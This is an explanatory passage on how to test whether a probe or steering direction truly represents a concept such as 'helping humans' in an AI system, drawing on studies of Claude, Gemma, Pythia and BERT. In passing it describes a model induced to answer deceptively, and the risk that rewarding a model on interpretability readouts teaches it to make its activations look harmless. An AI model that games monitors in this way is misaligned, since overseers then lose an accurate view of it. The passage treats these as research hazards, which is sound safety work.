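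In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence for a measure such as a shyness score. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing, such as a questionnaire and ratings from friends. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure does not track something else. Shy people may often be in a low mood, so scores for shyness and mood can correlate, but among equally shy people the shyness score should not depend on mood. Klein applies the same requirement to probes.

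Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the results. The programmers could do this by looking for two concepts, helping and obeying, once with stories that the system writes and once with matched pairs that people write. The table gives invented similarities between the four directions.

| | Obeying, from stories | Helping, from pairs | Obeying, from pairs |
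|---|---|---|---|
| Helping, from stories | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Obeying, from stories | | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Helping, from pairs | | | 0.7 |

The helping directions from stories and from pairs have a similarity of 0.4. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so this is some convergent evidence. But the helping direction from stories is twice as similar to the obeying direction from stories as it is to the helping direction from pairs. Much of it apparently comes from the stories, or from something that helping and obeying share. If a single language model had written both the stories and the pairs, patterns in its writing alone could account for the 0.4.

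### What activates the pattern

The simplest tests observe the system without changing it. The programmers run it on a large body of material that wasn't chosen to favor the candidate pattern, and look at when the pattern is most active. In the emotion study of Claude, this check exposed flaws in a classifier that had done well on the researchers' own dialogues.

The highest-scoring scenes can be misleading, though. In the toy network, the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0) mixes help and thanks equally, so in a large collection its highest scores would go to scenes with plenty of both. The top hundred might all show somebody helping, and the programmers would think they had an excellent detector. The mistake shows up only in lower-scoring scenes, so they should also label a random sample from the middle of the range and search for scenes of help that the candidate misses.

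When a pattern becomes active within a scene also helps show which concept it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors were generally most active in the parts of a story that expressed or implied the emotion. A pattern for helping should become active while the nurse is changing the bandage. If it peaks a minute later, when the patient thanks her, it probably represents gratitude instead.

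Researchers can also look at what the candidate connects to. In a language model, they can multiply a direction by the final weights, which turn activations into a score for each possible next token, and list the tokens that the direction makes more or less likely. Claude's "proud" vector raises the scores of "proud" and "trium", the beginning of "triumph", and lowers those of "worse" and "blamed". Some results are odd, such as the "angry" vector making "adventure" less likely.

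Even a perfect pattern for helping would probably make "thank" more likely, because people often thank those who help them. This test can reveal a badly wrong candidate, such as one that makes "potatoes" more likely, but it can't easily distinguish helping from its usual consequences. A brain-like AGI may not have a vocabulary of tokens, but its programmers could trace which other patterns the candidate tends to activate.

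### Descriptions in plain language

Some newer tools describe an activation in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether anyone in a scene is helping. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes the activation and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

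Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, points out that a false detail doesn't lower the score if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it. A released tool for Qwen-2.5-7B produced reconstructions well above chance, but only about 2% of the specific claims in its descriptions affected them. The other 98% may be true, but the score is not evidence for them. Suppose such a tool writes "a nurse at a bedside helps a patient", and the programmers care only about the verb. The nurse and the bedside may be enough to rebuild most of the activation, so the tool could have written "ignores" and scored nearly as well.

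Anthropic has published a method of this general kind for Claude. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that researchers changed Claude's output by editing the descriptions. This suggests that at least some of the descriptions captured something Claude was using. But the descriptions can contain false claims, and they vary with the layer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether a description reveals anything that one couldn't learn from the input. A tool that detects a hospital setting could report that someone is helping on that basis alone, whatever the activation contains about help. The programmers could measure how often their tool makes this mistake by testing it on hospital scenes in which nobody helps.

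### Adding and removing the pattern

Watching a pattern can't show whether the system uses it, which is one of the conditions for calling it a representation in the strict sense. To find out, researchers change the activation and see what happens. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h, where α sets the strength:

h′ = h + αd

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, so that its score becomes zero:

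h′ = h − ((h · d) / (d · d)) d

In the toy network, the scene with the nurse has the activation (4, 4, 1), and the direction for thanks is (0, 1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (4, 6, 1), which represents the same scene with warmer thanks. Ablating that direction gives (4, 0, 1), which is also the activation for the scene with the stranger who secretly pays off a debt.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether emotion vectors affect what Claude prefers. They wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, a total of 4,032 questions, and recorded which activity it favored. They then used the answers to compute an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting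 data into tables scored 1,374, and helping defraud elderly people scored 583.

Next, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated on the words describing the activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher Elo scores, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

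These correlations could exist even if the vectors had no influence on Claude's choices. The researchers therefore split the activities into two equal groups. They steered on the words for one group, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation, and left the other group as a control. They repeated this for each of 35 vectors. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effects closely followed the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

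The correlations predicted what happened when the researchers intervened on each vector, which is good convergent evidence. It is weaker evidence that the "blissful" vector represents bliss in particular. If Claude prefers whatever its activations represent as pleasant, each vector would shift its preferences according to how much pleasantness it contains, and the effects would match the correlations just as closely. One way to test this would be to remove pleasantness, the main axis along which the vectors differ, and rerun the experiment. A "helping" direction would need the same test, because helping is usually pleasant to read about.

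Steering adds more of a pattern to one thought, whereas Byrnes's edit would change the valence the critic assigns to the pattern wherever it occurs. The programmers could try that edit on a saved copy of the system that cannot act. They would raise the candidate's valence, have the copy imagine a list of plans, and read each plan's valence directly from the critic. If paying an actor to say thank you had a higher valence than secretly paying off a family's debt, they would discard the candidate. But this test covers only the plans on their list, and a capable system would think of others.

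### Effects with the wrong cause

A pattern can change behaviour in the expected way without representing the chosen concept. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tests models on arguments whose validity and plausibility can differ. For example, "all fish can fly, salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. In all ten models, plausibility affected validity judgements when the models answered without reasoning first. The directions for the two concepts were very similar, and steering along the plausibility direction changed the models' validity judgements. A researcher who had mistaken the plausibility direction for the validity direction would therefore have seen it pass a causal test.

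Similarly, if a system usually relies on thanks to judge whether someone has helped, steering along a direction for thanks will change its judgements about help.

Steering can also work by a route that the system never normally uses, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 4 when someone helps and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. The second is 0 in every ordinary scene, but changing it would affect later parts of the network. The direction (1, 1) scores an activation by adding the two numbers, so it detects help perfectly, giving 4 for help and 0 for everything else. Now the programmers take a scene without help, (0, 0), and move it along (1, 1) until it also scores 4, which gives (2, 2). The change in the second number alters the system's behaviour. The direction has therefore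 passed tests of both reading and steering, even though the system never used it to represent help.

Ablation would not expose the mistake. Removing the direction from a scene with help changes the activation from (4, 0) to (2, −2), which again disturbs the second number. A more useful check would be whether the edited activation resembles any that the network produces by itself, and neither (2, 2) nor (2, −2) does.

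*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that steering strengthens whichever answer a model already favoured. If so, steering an assistant that was about to help could make it more helpful whatever the direction represented. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain the results on Claude's preferences, because strengthening those preferences would have raised the scores of liked activities and lowered those of disliked ones, and would probably not have moved the average by hundreds of points. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" turned wrong answers into abstentions far more readily when the model had been unsure of them, which fits the hypothesis better. The programmers should therefore include tests in which the system would otherwise not help.

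A more direct check is to split a steering vector into its component features. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, did this for 950 concepts using a sparse autoencoder. The features for the intended concept were among the 20 largest at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This may be partly due to the autoencoder, since Mueller and colleagues found that a single concept is usually spread over several features.

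### Readable patterns that do little

A candidate pattern can also be easy for a probe to read but have almost no effect on the model's answers. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models at eight stages of training, for 48 combinations. From the earliest stage, a probe could read the property that mattered for each task with an AUROC of at least 0.990. But in 43 of the 48 combinations, steering along the probe's direction affected the models' answers no more than steering along random directions did. In four others, all early in training, it moved the answers the wrong way, and only one combination showed a clear effect in the right direction.

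The Pythia models are old and fairly small. Xun deliberately used the simplest kind of edit, at a single layer, and a more elaborate one might have worked. But someone who had seen only the AUROC would have expected the edit to succeed nearly everywhere.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. A probe for truth had an AUROC of 0.98 on the model's activations. Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction had some effect.

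The team then split the activations into 16,384 features and tried to find which ones were responsible. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating the 16 features that lined up best with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 features that ranked high on both lists and 0.8% for 16 random ones. Choosing neurons or features by their weight in a probe could therefore select mostly ones that have little effect on the system. When the selection took account of how active each feature was, ablating the 16 chosen features changed 17.6% of answers.

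The kind of change an ablation causes also matters. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the features that ranked high on both lists switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features did affect the answers, but removing them made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest.

Some failures may simply be due to a poor probe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) concerns models that abandon their answers. Ablating a direction whose probe scored 0.778 reduced these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. Ablating directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, but a statistically significant score evidently doesn't guarantee that ablation will have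 an effect.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the candidate is wrong. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity. The models probably also represented that identity elsewhere. Similarly, a world model could still recognise help after the programmers had removed a correct pattern for it.

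The system may have no particular desire to help anyone before Byrnes's programmers edit the critic, which gives them another reason to expect weak effects on behaviour. It could represent helping accurately and still make the same choices however much of the pattern they added. They would learn more by watching its predictions. Suppose the system imagines a man handing a stranger an envelope, and the programmers steer along the candidate. If the candidate represents helping, the system should now predict that the stranger will be better off next week, but if it represents being thanked, the system should predict a thank-you and not change its forecast of the stranger's finances.

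### Changing one thing at a time

This test works only if the edit changes help and leaves thanks unchanged. In the toy network, ablating the mixed direction (0.5, 0.5, 0) from the secret gift turns (4, 0, 1) into (2, −2, 1). Half of the help remains, and the second number, which tracks thanks, falls from 0 to −2. If the system then behaved differently, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

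*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how cleanly several methods make such edits. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT chose the right form (here "locks", not "lock") 98.6% of the time. The researchers edited its activations to change whether the subject, "boy", was singular or plural, while trying not to affect the same property of "keys".

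They then checked the edited activations with separate probes. Completeness is 1 if the probes now read the intended value for "boy" with certainty. Selectivity is 1 if their reading of "keys" has not changed. (This is not the "selectivity" that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.) Reliability combines the two scores as a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

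The table shows three of the methods at BERT's last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the opposite value along a set of directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nudges the activation until a non-linear probe reads the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes a set of directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

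Every method became less selective once the researchers made the edit strong enough. AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from how each method used those classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because every English noun is either singular or plural, so an activation with the property removed doesn't correspond to any sentence. Helping might be easier to remove, since many scenes contain no helping. But by the same reasoning, the programmers would do better to turn a scene with help into one without it than to delete the direction.

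Researchers have not settled which method is best. In the 2024 version of their paper, Canby and colleagues found that linear methods such as AlterRep did better than non-linear ones in the last few layers and worse in earlier layers. In the published version (2025), they found non-linear methods more reliable almost everywhere. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method that achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than three earlier ones in nearly all tests, including some on Llama-3-8B. However, all these scores come from probes, and a probe that detected thanks instead of help would give a bad edit a high score.

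### Byrnes's doubts about interpretability

Many of these tests assume that people can make sense of what they find inside the network. In 2026 Byrnes warned against relying on that. He argued that a world model is huge and keeps changing, and that some of its contents may be hard to put into words, like the thousands of learned habits a charismatic salesperson relies on. He also expects that a company that kept pausing its system to study it would fall behind a careless competitor that ran its own at full speed. Some people reply that a brain-like AGI might be easier to interpret than a language model, but Byrnes considers this beside the point because the same difficulties would remain.

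"Helping humans" is a fairly favourable case. People talk about helping all the time, and the programmers need to understand only this concept and its close correlates, not everything the salesperson knows. The salesperson's habits could still cause trouble, because if the system recognises help partly by cues that nobody can name, the programmers won't know to test for them.

Automating the tests would ease the problem of speed. Once the programmers have a collection of test scenes, they can run it every night on a copy of the system, while the original keeps working, and investigate whenever the candidate's scores change. These nightly tests would also catch some of the drift that Byrnes expects in a system that keeps learning. Building the collection need not take many people, since language models wrote and judged many of Klein's edits. But a fixed collection goes out of date as the system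 forms new concepts, and the programmers may not learn of a change until after the system has done something irreversible.

### Tests for "helping humans"

Programmers would probably try many candidates, and some wrong ones would pass by luck. If they test 100 wrong candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The programmers should therefore hold back some tests until they have chosen a candidate, and preferably have other people write those tests.

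Researchers should also finish testing the candidate pattern before they edit the critic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model when descriptions of its activations look harmless would encourage it to produce activations that the tool describes as harmless. Similarly, a system that already values the candidate pattern has a reason to keep it active, whether or not anyone is helping.

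The next table lists the main things that a candidate pattern for "helping humans" might represent instead. Most of the scenes come from earlier examples. Each test checks for one of these alternatives, so a candidate needs to pass all the tests.

| Rival reading | Test that would expose it | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The word "helping" | Compare a menu that offers "a second helping of potatoes" with a silent film of a man carrying his neighbour's shopping | Whether the pattern treats acted help as real |
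| Being thanked | See whether activity peaks during the help or at the thanks, then change only the thanks | Other signs of help that nobody thought to vary, such as a look of relief |
| Obeying | Have a driver refuse to take a closed bridge and get his passenger to her train another way | How the pattern scores help that nobody asked for |
| Pleasing | Keep a student delighted with her tutor's corrections, but make the corrections wrong | Harm that appears only years later |
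| Looking helpful to an observer | Stage a scene in which a filter clears the water in a well but its installer knows that arsenic remains | Harm that no human knows how to detect |
| Pleasantness | Describe a rescue coldly and a swindle warmly, then remove the pleasantness axis and steer again | Whether what remains is help or another mixture |
| Helping one person at another's expense | Give a patient an earlier appointment that nobody wanted, then one taken from someone sicker | How much harm to others the pattern tolerates |
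| Help by anyone | Keep the act the same and change whether the system or somebody else performs it | Whether the system is sincere |
| Information that the system doesn't use | Steer along the pattern and see whether predictions about the recipient's life change | Whether the edit worked by a route the system never normally uses |
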